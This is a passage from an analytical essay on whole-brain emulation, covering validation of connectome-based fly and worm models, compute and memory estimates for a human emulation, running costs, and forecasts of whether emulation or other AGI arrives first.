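The fly's body had 148 sensors reporting the positions and movements of its legs and body. The team mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, rewarding it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. They didn't train the worm's connections.

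The result walked very realistically, with natural joint movements and coordinated legs. But worms have no legs, and the activity of the simulated worm neurons had no biological meaning. All the learning took place in the added network, which learned to turn whatever signals it received into walking.

A virtual fly can move realistically without a copied brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of a network trained on recordings of real flies. Behaviour is evidence for an emulation only to the extent that a wrong model would have failed to produce it. If training can produce a convincing walk with a worm's brain, or with no brain at all, the walk is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate.

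The sphinx is a separate model from Eon's fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to connect its parts, but Eon says it set the links by hand and used controllers trained to imitate walking. The same doubt applies in both cases. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, agreeing that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and saying he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

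*eLife* published *The digital sphinx*, by Brunton and colleagues, with three reviews in August 2026. The editors rated the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but wanted more analysis. One reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had asserted, without testing it, that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's, and asked them to try random and shuffled networks. The omission is odd in a paper about careless interpretation, especially since Shiu and colleagues had run a shuffled control on their own model in 2024.

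Two reviewers suggested that the worm's brain might have contributed to the walking. Worms crawl and flies walk by repeating a rhythm, so the trained network could have used a rhythm from the worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cycles in the worm neurons to signals from the stepping legs, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. One of these reviewers also expected a similar result to be harder to get with behaviour such as navigating by sight. If so, varied and demanding behaviour would be better evidence than walking.

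The same reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start. Anyone who builds a human emulation will face this problem, since nobody will know in advance whether the emulation is right.

### Tests that would count

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. Three kinds of test would be much harder for a wrong model to pass than a walking test.

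One test is to predict brain activity that the modellers didn't use to build or adjust the model, preferably in new kinds of situations. For a fly, the Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking the internal compass, a circuit whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. A model that failed would clearly be missing something, but passing isn't enough, because the digital twins described earlier can predict activity they weren't trained on without reproducing the brain's wiring.

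Modellers can rule out more of these imitations by activating or silencing a neuron in the model to predict the effect, then testing the prediction in a living animal. A model that has only learned which neurons tend to be active together will often predict the wrong effect. Shiu and colleagues' experiments are the best example so far, and the same approach could be extended to longer behaviours and to several neurons at once. Modellers should also run the same tests on a model with shuffled wiring, to show how much of the score comes from the real connectome.

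The most demanding test is whether something an animal has learned survives the copying. Kaufman's test for worms uses two groups trained to respond in opposite ways. Every model would have the same virtual body and controllers, so only the scanned brains could explain a consistent difference between the groups. Guessing would give the right response half the time, so the chance of ten models all being right by luck is about 1 in 1,000.

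None of the fly models described here could pass. They use the wiring of an untrained animal and have no plasticity, and Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories. For a model to pass, researchers would need to read the strengths of an individual animal's synapses accurately from its preserved brain.

A human emulation would have to pass the memory test only if it was meant to preserve a particular person. But every kind of human emulation would be hard to check with tests that interfere with the brain, because researchers can't silence neurons throughout a healthy person's brain. Most of the confidence in a human emulation would therefore have to come from methods that had already worked in animals.

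### The worm as an early indicator

In October 2024, the Metaculus question *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* had a community prediction of 30% from 112 forecasters. The upload must be "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists", so a company's own announcement would not be enough. The forecast is now more than two years old and predates BAAIWorm, Eon's fly and the sphinx.

Whether the worm is emulated by 2030 should be known decades before the median date for a human emulation, but how much the result changes the human forecast depends on how closely the two are linked. Suppose success with the worm would raise the Metaculus forecast of a human emulation before 2042 from 25% to 50%. If the chance of success is 30%, failure would have to lower the forecast to about 14% for the forecasts to be consistent, since 30% of 50 plus 70% of 14 is roughly 25. If success would raise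 it only to 30%, failure would lower it only to about 23%.

Success with the worm would probably be stronger evidence about the prospects for whole-brain emulation than failure would. A worm model that convinced sceptical neuroscientists would show for the first time that researchers can turn a scan of a nervous system into a faithful working copy. Failure could just mean that nobody paid for the work, or that the worm's unusual neurons make it harder to model than its size suggests. Failure would also be only weak evidence against the scenario in which powerful AI solves the remaining problems, because Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI is November 2030, after the worm question's deadline.

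## What it would take to run a human brain on computers

A single modern graphics processor (GPU) can run the worm and fly models. Schons points out that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. Running a model of a human brain would take a large data centre, and its size would depend mostly on the synapses.

### Counting the operations

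Most simulation programs advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds and recalculate every neuron and synapse at each step. The demand is then

operations per second = 10,000 × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Zanichelli and colleagues work through two scenarios. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as in Shiu's fly model, and synapses with fixed strengths. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. The table assumes 170 trillion synapses and, for the simple scenario, a minimum of one operation per synapse per step.

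| | Simple | More detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per step | About 4 | 345 |
| Operations per synapse per step | At least 1 | 8 |
| All neurons, operations per second | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| All synapses, operations per second | At least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for about 98% of the computation in the detailed scenario and even more in the simple one. A detailed neuron takes almost 90 times as much computation as a simple one, but the total rises at most about eightfold. Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glial cells.

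The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* converts the detailed total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second into H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Each H100 can do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so about 200,000 would be needed. The essay also corrects the comparison with xAI's Colossus. Zanichelli and colleagues put the speed of the cluster's first 100,000 H100s at 10²⁰ operations a second, but that speed comes from circuits built for the dense matrix arithmetic of AI models. Brain models can't use those circuits because their connections are sparse and irregular. On its ordinary circuits, that version of Colossus would reach only about half the speed needed.

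### Why moving data is harder than arithmetic

Each synapse in the detailed model takes up about 16 bytes of memory, so the whole brain needs 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 34,000 chips could hold everything. But an H100 can read only about 3 terabytes a second, enough to go through its full memory about 37 times a second, and the simulation has to go through all its data 10,000 times a second. That would take about nine million chips, each with its memory nearly empty. Software that reuses data while it is still on the processor might cut this tenfold, to 900,000, which is still more than four times the number of chips needed for the arithmetic.

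Memory capacity, like bandwidth, has grown much more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a current American supercomputer. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory.

Spikes also have to travel between chips. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a human-scale simulation on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. The simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1% of the hardware's theoretical peak of about 2.2 quintillion.

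### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of synapse updates involve no new spike. An event-driven program skips those updates. When a spike arrives, the program calculates how far the synapse has decayed since the last one and then applies the new spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 operations a second to update a synapse constantly. If neurons fire once a second on average, the computation needed for synapses falls 800-fold, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

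The neurons' share doesn't fall, because the voltages in their compartments change continuously. The total therefore falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷, almost all of it now from the neurons. The program also reads memory far less often, but it still has to keep every synapse in memory, so the number of chips now depends on their memory capacity.

The LessWrong essay combines event-driven updating with three other changes to reach its estimate of 10,000–40,000 chips.

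| Step | Estimated effect | How well grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Update synapses only on spikes | Whole model runs 10–50 times faster | The operation count is solid; the losses from spreading the work over thousands of chips are a guess |
| Store most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 | Twice the speed, a third less memory | The speed is a chip specification; slow learning processes may need more precision |
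| Add long-term plasticity | Twice the memory, about twice the arithmetic | A guess, since nobody knows the full rules |
| Delete the weakest 50–90% of synapses | 2–10 times less memory | Untested in detailed brain models |

The central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that researchers can delete a good share of the synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which is the least tested assumption. Without that step, the model needs about 3.5 petabytes of memory, or roughly 40,000 chips. If the variables that govern learning have to stay at full precision, it needs 4.5 petabytes and about 56,000 chips. According to the essay, these are rough calculations by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

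The estimate is less sensitive to errors in how much arithmetic the emulation needs. After the savings, arithmetic alone would need about 5,000 chips, so 40,000 would be enough even if the emulation needed eight times as much arithmetic. That margin would disappear if an event-driven program used as small a share of its hardware's capacity as the LineShine run did.

Even the number of synapses is uncertain. Feng and colleagues use 100 trillion, but Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, conservatively estimate a quadrillion, which would raise the number of chips needed from 40,000 to about 235,000. Tens of thousands of chips is a reasonable guess for this level of detail, but 10,000 looks optimistic.

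Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's spiking in hardware, are already event-driven, but they are still far too small. Intel's Hala Point system has 128 billion synapses, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

### The human-scale runs

The best-documented run at human scale is still the Fudan University simulation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that it used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. The usual figure for its speed, 1/120 of real time, applies when neurons fired about 30 times a second. When they fired 7 times a second, it ran at 1/65 of real time. The simulation advanced in one-millisecond steps, so it did a tenth as many updates as the scenarios above require.

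To build the model, the team scanned one member's brain with MRI and divided it into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each. They assigned neurons to each block according to its amount of grey matter. They used a second type of MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random, so another draw from the same scan would have produced a different network.

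To set the synapses' strengths, the team fitted a smaller model, with 200 million neurons, to recordings of blood flow in the same brain, then took the full model's strengths from the resulting distributions. In a visual task, the output closely matched the real recordings in the region used to set the input, but the average correlation across the whole brain was only 0.52.

None of the model's neurons corresponds to a particular neuron in the scanned brain, and its synapses don't change through learning, so running it faster or with more synapses wouldn't make it an emulation.

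The LineShine run of September 2026 simulated as many neurons but about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion, on 18,432 computing nodes. Feng and colleagues don't give its speed relative to a real brain. They also derived the wiring from MRI and left out plasticity because they thought the biological evidence was too limited to set its parameters.

The LineShine program can save memory by regenerating a synapse from a random seed whenever it has to transmit a spike, instead of storing it. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use by 78% in a test on a small part of the brain. Regeneration works only if the synapses never change and a formula can reproduce them. A scanned connectome that learns would meet neither condition, so the LineShine run, which used a random network, probably makes the memory problem look easier than it would be for an emulation.

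Simulations with detailed neurons are much smaller. In 2025 a team including researchers from the Allen Institute simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and according to Feng and colleagues it ran on 145,728 nodes. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the developers of a faster way to build networks on GPUs project that Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could handle 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has.

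### Whether hardware still limits the date

Judging by memory and speed alone, computers that could run a moderately detailed human emulation already exist. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In the LessWrong essay, the version that keeps every synapse needs 3.5 petabytes and at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Wang and Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories also judged in 2024 that the largest machines were "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse.

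Nobody has shown that such a model would run at natural speed, and every human-scale run with a published speed has been at least 60 times slower. Speed matters for testing as well as use, because some kinds of learning take months. At the Fudan model's speeds, simulating one year would take 65 to 119 years. Better software could probably close much of this gap, since neuroscientists have only recently begun to use GPUs at scale.

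More biological detail would be a bigger obstacle. If each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would require 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which would take about 230,000 H100s even at the faster 16-bit rate. Event-driven updating wouldn't help much.

Fitting the model to data would also take computing time, but Zanichelli and colleagues say they can't estimate how much. A thousand one-hour trial runs on 20,000 chips would cost about $40 million, far less than the tens of billions of dollars that Schons expects a human emulation to cost. If the fit needed a million such runs, they would cost $40 billion.

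At five compartments per neuron, hardware probably no longer determines when a human brain could be emulated. A project that had the missing biological data could rent or build a big enough computer within a few years. Hardware would become the limit again only if a faithful emulation needed hundreds of compartments per neuron or had to simulate much of the brain's chemistry.

### The price of an hour

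Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Across the range of 10,000–40,000 chips, the cost is $20,000–$80,000 an hour.

In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), users also forecast this price, as the cost of one subjective hour (an hour as the emulated brain would experience it). The median forecast was about $13,500 in early 2025, $7,620 in October 2025 (with an interquartile range of $138 to $381,000), and $5,306 in 2026. Only 41 people have made a forecast.

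The forecast price looks lower than the LessWrong estimate, but it is for when the first emulation runs, which may be decades away. Computing should be cheaper by then, although its price has fallen more slowly than some people expected. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, estimated that 10¹⁸ operations a second cost around $100,000 an hour and that the price was falling tenfold about every four years. At that rate, it would now be about $130 an hour. On an H100's ordinary circuits, it is about $30,000 an hour, a little under a third of her 2015 figure.

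Even at that slow pace, today's $40,000 would fall to about $300 by November 2073, the median date for the first emulation. The forecasters' median of $7,620 is much higher, perhaps because they expect emulations to need more detail than the LessWrong essay assumes, or because they think someone will run the first one as soon as it is barely affordable.

### Competing with other AI

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation would cost 200 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. Running it faster would narrow the gap somewhat. At natural speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step. The LessWrong essay estimates that the neurons' arithmetic takes 11 microseconds. The emulation might therefore run at up to five times natural speed, which would leave 9 microseconds per step for everything else. An hour of its work would then cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's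 rate.

Other AI is far cheaper to run than an emulation. If a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of it. The LessWrong essay estimates that an AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, whereas an emulation that took several hours to write it would cost more than $100,000. Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they would reduce the cost of both.

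Chip supply would also be a problem. The essay uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, which together could run about 2,000 emulations.

Emulations might become competitive if researchers could train a much smaller neural network to reproduce what an emulation does. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That would take about 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, less than many professionals earn. But nobody knows whether such a network would still behave like the original after months of new experience.

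## Why most forecasters expect another route first, and how soon emulation could follow

In mid-2026, Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, 43 years before their median for a human emulation. That gap is the simplest reason to expect emulation to come second, but it doesn't fully explain why users give emulation only a 1% chance of coming first, because the two forecasts overlap. Users give a 25% chance that general AI arrives after October 2036 and a 25% chance that emulation arrives before 2042.

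### Dates for AGI and the recent pace

Forecasts for AGI have moved much more than forecasts for emulation. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users once expected AGI in about 50 years, but by 2025 expected it in about five. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

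In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about another demanding milestone, when AI beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives separate medians for experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Both groups assumed that AI will reach the milestone this century, so their medians would be later without that assumption.

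| Forecasters | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperforms people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Only the last date is later than the 2073 median for emulation, and that date depends on employers adopting AI as well as on what AI can do.

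Recent progress makes the dates around 2050 look late. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The remaining projects may be harder, and a forecast about every occupation has to allow for the one that takes longest to automate. But nothing in emulation research has advanced at a similar speed, and the largest brain mapped in full is still a fly's.

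If the arrival dates of emulation and AGI were independent, a rough calculation from the Metaculus date forecasts would give emulation about a 13% chance of coming first, compared with the 1% forecast. The calculation splits the AGI forecast into four equally likely periods and takes a typical year from each, say 2027, 2029, 2034 and, for the open-ended last period, 2050. In the emulation forecast, the chances of emulation arriving before those years are about 2%, 6%, 12% and 31%, which average about 13%.

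If the two forecasts describe the same beliefs, Metaculus users must therefore think that the dates are linked. The obvious link is that most early emulations would need AGI's help. Sandberg's model leaves out that help and gives emulation a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 20% chance by 2053. With the same four AGI dates, emulation comes first about 4% of the time, almost entirely because of the quarter of cases in which AGI is late. So a forecaster who expects AGI around 2050 should give emulation a much better chance of coming first than 1%, perhaps 15%.

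### Money and people

The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts global spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year, and spending on emulation in the low tens of millions. At $150 billion and $30 million, AI spending is 5,000 times as high. Far fewer people work on emulation, too. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 worldwide.

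AI companies can also sell their current models to fund the next ones. A partial emulation of a worm has no comparable market, so emulation research depends on grants and donations for decades before it has much to sell.

The funding gap could close if investors changed their minds, but only slowly. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year. The LessWrong essay argues that the field probably couldn't absorb that much quickly, because hiring and training people and building laboratories takes years. It predicts that the money would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

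Current spending is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI progress stalled, because some of that money might then go to other routes. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, builds on an argument by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner that AGI will come "this decade or bust". Companies are multiplying the computing power behind their models at a rate they can't sustain for long. If that isn't enough to produce AGI, progress should slow, and Koene sees this as a reason to continue emulation research as a hedge. He has promoted the field for many years, but his point doesn't depend on optimism about emulation.

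### The partial-knowledge argument

Even if mainstream AI stalled, brain-like AI might still arrive before emulation. According to the partial-knowledge argument, researchers who understood neurons well enough to emulate a brain would already know enough to build an AI on the same principles, and could build it sooner than an emulation.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues from the difference between what a circuit does and how it does it. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes a group of about 30 neurons that produces a rhythm in crustaceans. Scientists have its full wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, yet according to a book he quotes, they still can't fully explain how it works. An engineer could produce a rhythm in an AI system with a single line of code.

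Byrnes also describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by artificial evolution. It used only 37 logic gates to do a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, and apparently relied on stray electrical effects that its wiring diagram wouldn't show. Copying such a circuit would require measuring all those effects, but building a conventional circuit for the same job would not. He expects brains to be full of similar tricks, because evolution uses whatever works.

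This leads him to the odd conclusion that the principles of human intelligence may be easier to find than a full explanation of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers know what they want from intelligence, such as conversation and invention, but they often can't tell whether a detail of a worm's neurons is an accident or helps the worm in some rare situation. If he is right, we can learn a lot about emulation, but very little about AGI, from forty years of failure with the worm.

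*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), also by Byrnes, lists cases in which the details of neurons surprised researchers. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes. The neurons do not synchronise through synapses or electrical junctions, and researchers took about twenty years from the first key experiments to build a model that reproduced the bursts. In that model, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. Animals also learn to avoid a food if they feel ill a few hours after eating it, apparently because a new taste sets off chemical changes in their neurons that last three to eight hours. Experiments that track only the previous few seconds would miss this effect.

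Eth reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what each route requires, even though he thinks it would be safer for emulation to come first. Emulation needs less conceptual understanding than brain-like AI but more knowledge of details. Engineers building brain-like AI can fill a gap in their knowledge with their own algorithm if it does the same job, but engineers emulating a brain can't. Eth also expects emulation to require more computing power and nanoscale probes inside living brains, which brain-like AI might not need.

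People often illustrate the argument with aircraft and birds, as *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* does. Engineers built aircraft without copying feathers and muscles, and nobody has yet built an artificial bird that matches a real one. The analogy is helpful, but it leaves out cases where copying nature worked. Schons, who uses it to distinguish AI models from brain models, points out that many drugs and materials came from borrowing nature's solutions. Copying is quicker when nature's design is easy to work out, which so far has been very hard to do for brains.

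The argument has three premises, some better supported than others. One is that nobody can emulate a brain without learning how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that someone could, but a team that doesn't know what a hippocampus is supposed to do can't easily tell whether its model of one is working, or which missing detail to look for when it isn't.

Another premise is that knowledge of the brain leads to better AI. The LessWrong essay lists 20 important ideas in the history of deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the neural network and the convolutional network of 1989. Five have a weak connection and 13 have none, including the transformer. The author guesses that neuroscience now speeds up AI progress by about 3% on average, though most likely not at all. This is evidence against the premise, but the influence may be weak only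 because neuroscientists haven't yet discovered the useful principles. The author also considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that would bring AGI forward by five years, and calls this estimate generous.

The last premise is that once researchers had the relevant knowledge, they could finish brain-like AI sooner than an emulation. This seems the safest of the three, because an emulation also needs a complete scan of a human brain and a working model of everything in it, including the hormones and instincts that keep a person sane. Byrnes is less confident of a simple explanation for instincts than for the cortex, but an AI developer can leave most instincts out.

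Some parts of emulation research would help AI more than others. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the concern that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would mainly speed up AI. A reply to the post makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, because a map shows where the connections go but not the learning rules, which an AI developer would most want. Heavy spending on maps could therefore bring emulation closer while helping brain-like AI less than other emulation research would.

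The partial-knowledge argument matters if AGI arrives late. If AGI arrives around 2030, the argument isn't needed to explain why emulation comes later, since AI developers are approaching AGI with little help from neuroscience. To reduce the 4% from Sandberg's model to 1%, brain-like AI would have to beat emulation in about three-quarters of the cases where emulation would otherwise come first. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would happen.

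### Hanson's case for emulation first

Expecting emulation first used to be less unusual. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, describes an older survey that asked which approaches might lead to human-level AI. Of the respondents from AGI conferences, 46% included emulation in their answers, while none of those from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

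Hanson's best-known argument is that copying requires less understanding than designing, an idea that also underlies Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, Hanson suggests that this holds for brains because their main job is to process signals, so evolution should have kept the parts that carry signals fairly separate from the rest of the cell's machinery. Modellers could then ignore most of the chemistry.

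As evidence, he points to artificial ears and eyes, which let some deaf people hear and some blind people see. These devices are weaker support than they appear, because their designers knew what signals a working ear or eye should produce and built something simpler to produce them, without copying the organ's cells. That is closer to what Byrnes recommends. The oxytocin neurons are also a direct counterexample to the idea that signals stay in separate channels, though a few such circuits don't show that most of the brain works that way.

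Hanson also argues that designing AI will be slow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that real systems such as organisms and industries improve through lots of little things, and he expects the same of intelligence. If human intelligence consists of thousands of small tricks, AI designers have to rediscover or replace each one, while an emulation would copy them all at once. He says he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

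He could be right about the many small tricks but wrong about which route comes first. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the *Remote Labor Index* might have come from hundreds of modest improvements, but it took only 13 months. With enough money and people, and now with AI doing much of the work, developers can make small improvements very quickly. Models also pick up many tricks by training on huge amounts of human writing, without anyone having to identify or program them.

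In 2024 Hanson still expected emulations before other cheap human-level AI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* He guessed that emulation would be possible within a century and that AGI might take longer. The topic list for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes human-level AI in 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. So he disagrees with Metaculus users far more about AGI than about emulation. Someone who accepted his view of copying but expected AGI in 2030 would still expect emulation to come second.

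Emulation could be the first route to human-level AI without producing anything like the society Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. As Eth points out, that society would also require emulations to become cheaper than human workers and spread through the economy before anyone, including the emulations themselves, built another kind of AGI. Byrnes thinks that if uploads did come before brain-like AGI, they would probably keep their lead for a couple of years at most.

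### What a long halt to AI development would change

Emulation could arrive first if governments stopped AI development before AGI, but emulation researchers would then have to finish without AGI's help. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 22 years away, so the halt would have to last at least that long.

The LessWrong essay treats a halt's risk of collapse as constant, so a halt that lasts L years on average has an e^(−T/L) chance of surviving for T years. The table compares the 22 years researchers might need on their own with the one year they might need with help from very powerful AI.

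| Average length of halt | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 1% |
| 10 years | 90% | 11% |
| 20 years | 95% | 33% |
| 50 years | 98% | 64% |

If a halt in AI development began after AGI, it would need to last only about a year for emulation to arrive, but AGI would already have come first. Emulation is most likely to come first if the halt begins just short of AGI and existing AI can still be used to trace neurons and analyse experiments. The wait for emulation would then be between one and 22 years, but nobody has made a good estimate within that range.

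If governments enforced the halt by limiting large clusters of AI chips, they would also block an emulation that needed tens of thousands of chips, unless they made an exception. They would also have to decide whether to allow research on brain-like AI, which uses much of the same neuroscience as emulation.

The essay gives a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a moratorium, assuming that emulations would be useful for safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a halt begins soon, and that it would last 20 years on average. If it began, it would have about a 26% chance of lasting until 2053, and Sandberg's model gives a 20% chance that emulation will have arrived by then. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 0.5% chance of emulation coming first this way. A halt is one of the few ways emulation could come first, but it is compatible with a forecast of around 1%. If a halt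 lasted past 2060 and no emulation had arrived, the Metaculus question would be void, so the outcome wouldn't count against emulation.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

The LessWrong essay gives the most detailed estimate of the delay, dividing the work into three stages. It assumes that superintelligent AI is available from the start and has removed every obstacle that isn't physical. The first general AI system that Metaculus users are forecasting could arrive some time before superintelligence, in which case the gap between AGI and emulation would be longer than the essay's figures.

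| Stage | Estimate | What AI speeds up | What chemistry and biology fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning neurons' rules | 3–12 months | Choosing and analysing experiments, replacing some with simulations | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Validating on mice | 2–4 months | Tracing neurons, fitting the model | Preparing and scanning each brain takes weeks |
| Scanning a human | 2–4 months | Tracing neurons, controlling robots | Chemical preparation takes several weeks |

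Researchers need to learn the rules for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how those inputs change it over hours and days. They would grow neurons in the laboratory, stimulate them, then preserve them and measure their molecules. Each measurement destroys the cell, so it shows only one moment. In the optimistic case, they would grow one batch to work out the rules and another to check them, which would take three to six months. With three or four batches, this stage would take six months to a year.

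Nobody knows how many measurements the team would need. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. AI could choose more informative experiments, but it couldn't make the cells grow much faster.

Simulating the molecules in part of a neuron avoids the wait. This currently costs about $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30–100 in the laboratory, though a simulation shows every molecule at every moment. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost, and a superintelligent AI should excel at finding them. The shortest estimates depend on this. Even then, the team would want to check the simulations against at least one batch of real neurons, which may not behave in a dish as they do in a brain full of hormones and other signals.

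For validation, the team would scan at least one mouse brain, run the model and compare its behaviour with that of living mice. A scan with the faster expansion microscopes would take about seven microscope-years, so 80 machines could finish it in about a month. The essay allows for one or two rounds of corrections.

That seems too few, given how badly simpler models have done. Learning is especially slow to test. The essay's upper limit for a human emulation is five times natural speed, at which simulating a year of experience takes ten weeks. If the model drifted into abnormal behaviour near the end, the team would have to correct the rules and run it again. A cautious team might also want to emulate monkeys successfully before it scanned a person.

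Scanning a human brain in one year would require around 16,000 microscopes, whose components would cost $1–2 billion in total, and 1,000–2,000 people or an equivalent number of robots to process the tissue. Finishing in three months would require four times as many of everything, including about 64,000 microscopes. Nobody makes suitable microscopes in such numbers, so to avoid a delay, the team would have to order them before the mouse experiments had shown which molecules to label.

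The essay expresses doubt that superintelligence would find a fundamentally better way to scan. The scanner has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, scattered through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, and every known way to do this in a living brain would be too coarse or would damage it. X-rays are the least settled case. A commenter in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Dalrymple's plan, cites Logan Collins's estimate that scanning a human brain would take about one year. The LessWrong essay says that the methods demonstrated so far at synaptic resolution would take millions of years. If the one-year estimate is right, human scanning would need far fewer machines, but the team would still have to learn the rules and test them on animals.

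The low ends of the three stages add up to seven months and the high ends to 20. The essay's very optimistic total is about six months, which requires about $10 billion in equipment and nearly everything working the first time. It says that more than 12 months is more realistic, and its summary allows for several years. Several years seems the better guess, because each stage depends on the one before. Even for a fly, researchers have mapped the brain's wiring but haven't learned the rules all its neurons follow or validated a model of the whole brain.

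On this view, progress before AGI would make little difference. The essay's author guesses that it would shorten the work left afterward by half a month if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is 20 years away. A completed mouse connectome might lack the necessary molecular labels, and a much more capable AI would redo most of the analysis anyway. The date of emulation would then depend mainly on the date of AGI.

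### What each view implies for a median in the 2070s

Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply along the pipeline, partly because chemistry is slow, but also because laboratory skills take years to learn, equipment is expensive and the use of human tissue raises ethical questions. The LessWrong essay's author quotes him and basically agrees, at least about the years before AGI. The two disagree only if Schons's doubts also apply to much more powerful AI with billions of dollars to spend, which he doesn't discuss.

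The disagreement is about how much of the schedule AI can't shorten. If steps AI can't speed up take a quarter of Schons's 22 years, even infinitely fast AI would leave five and a half years of work. If they take half, it would leave 11. Finishing in one year is possible only if those steps take up less than 5% of the schedule.

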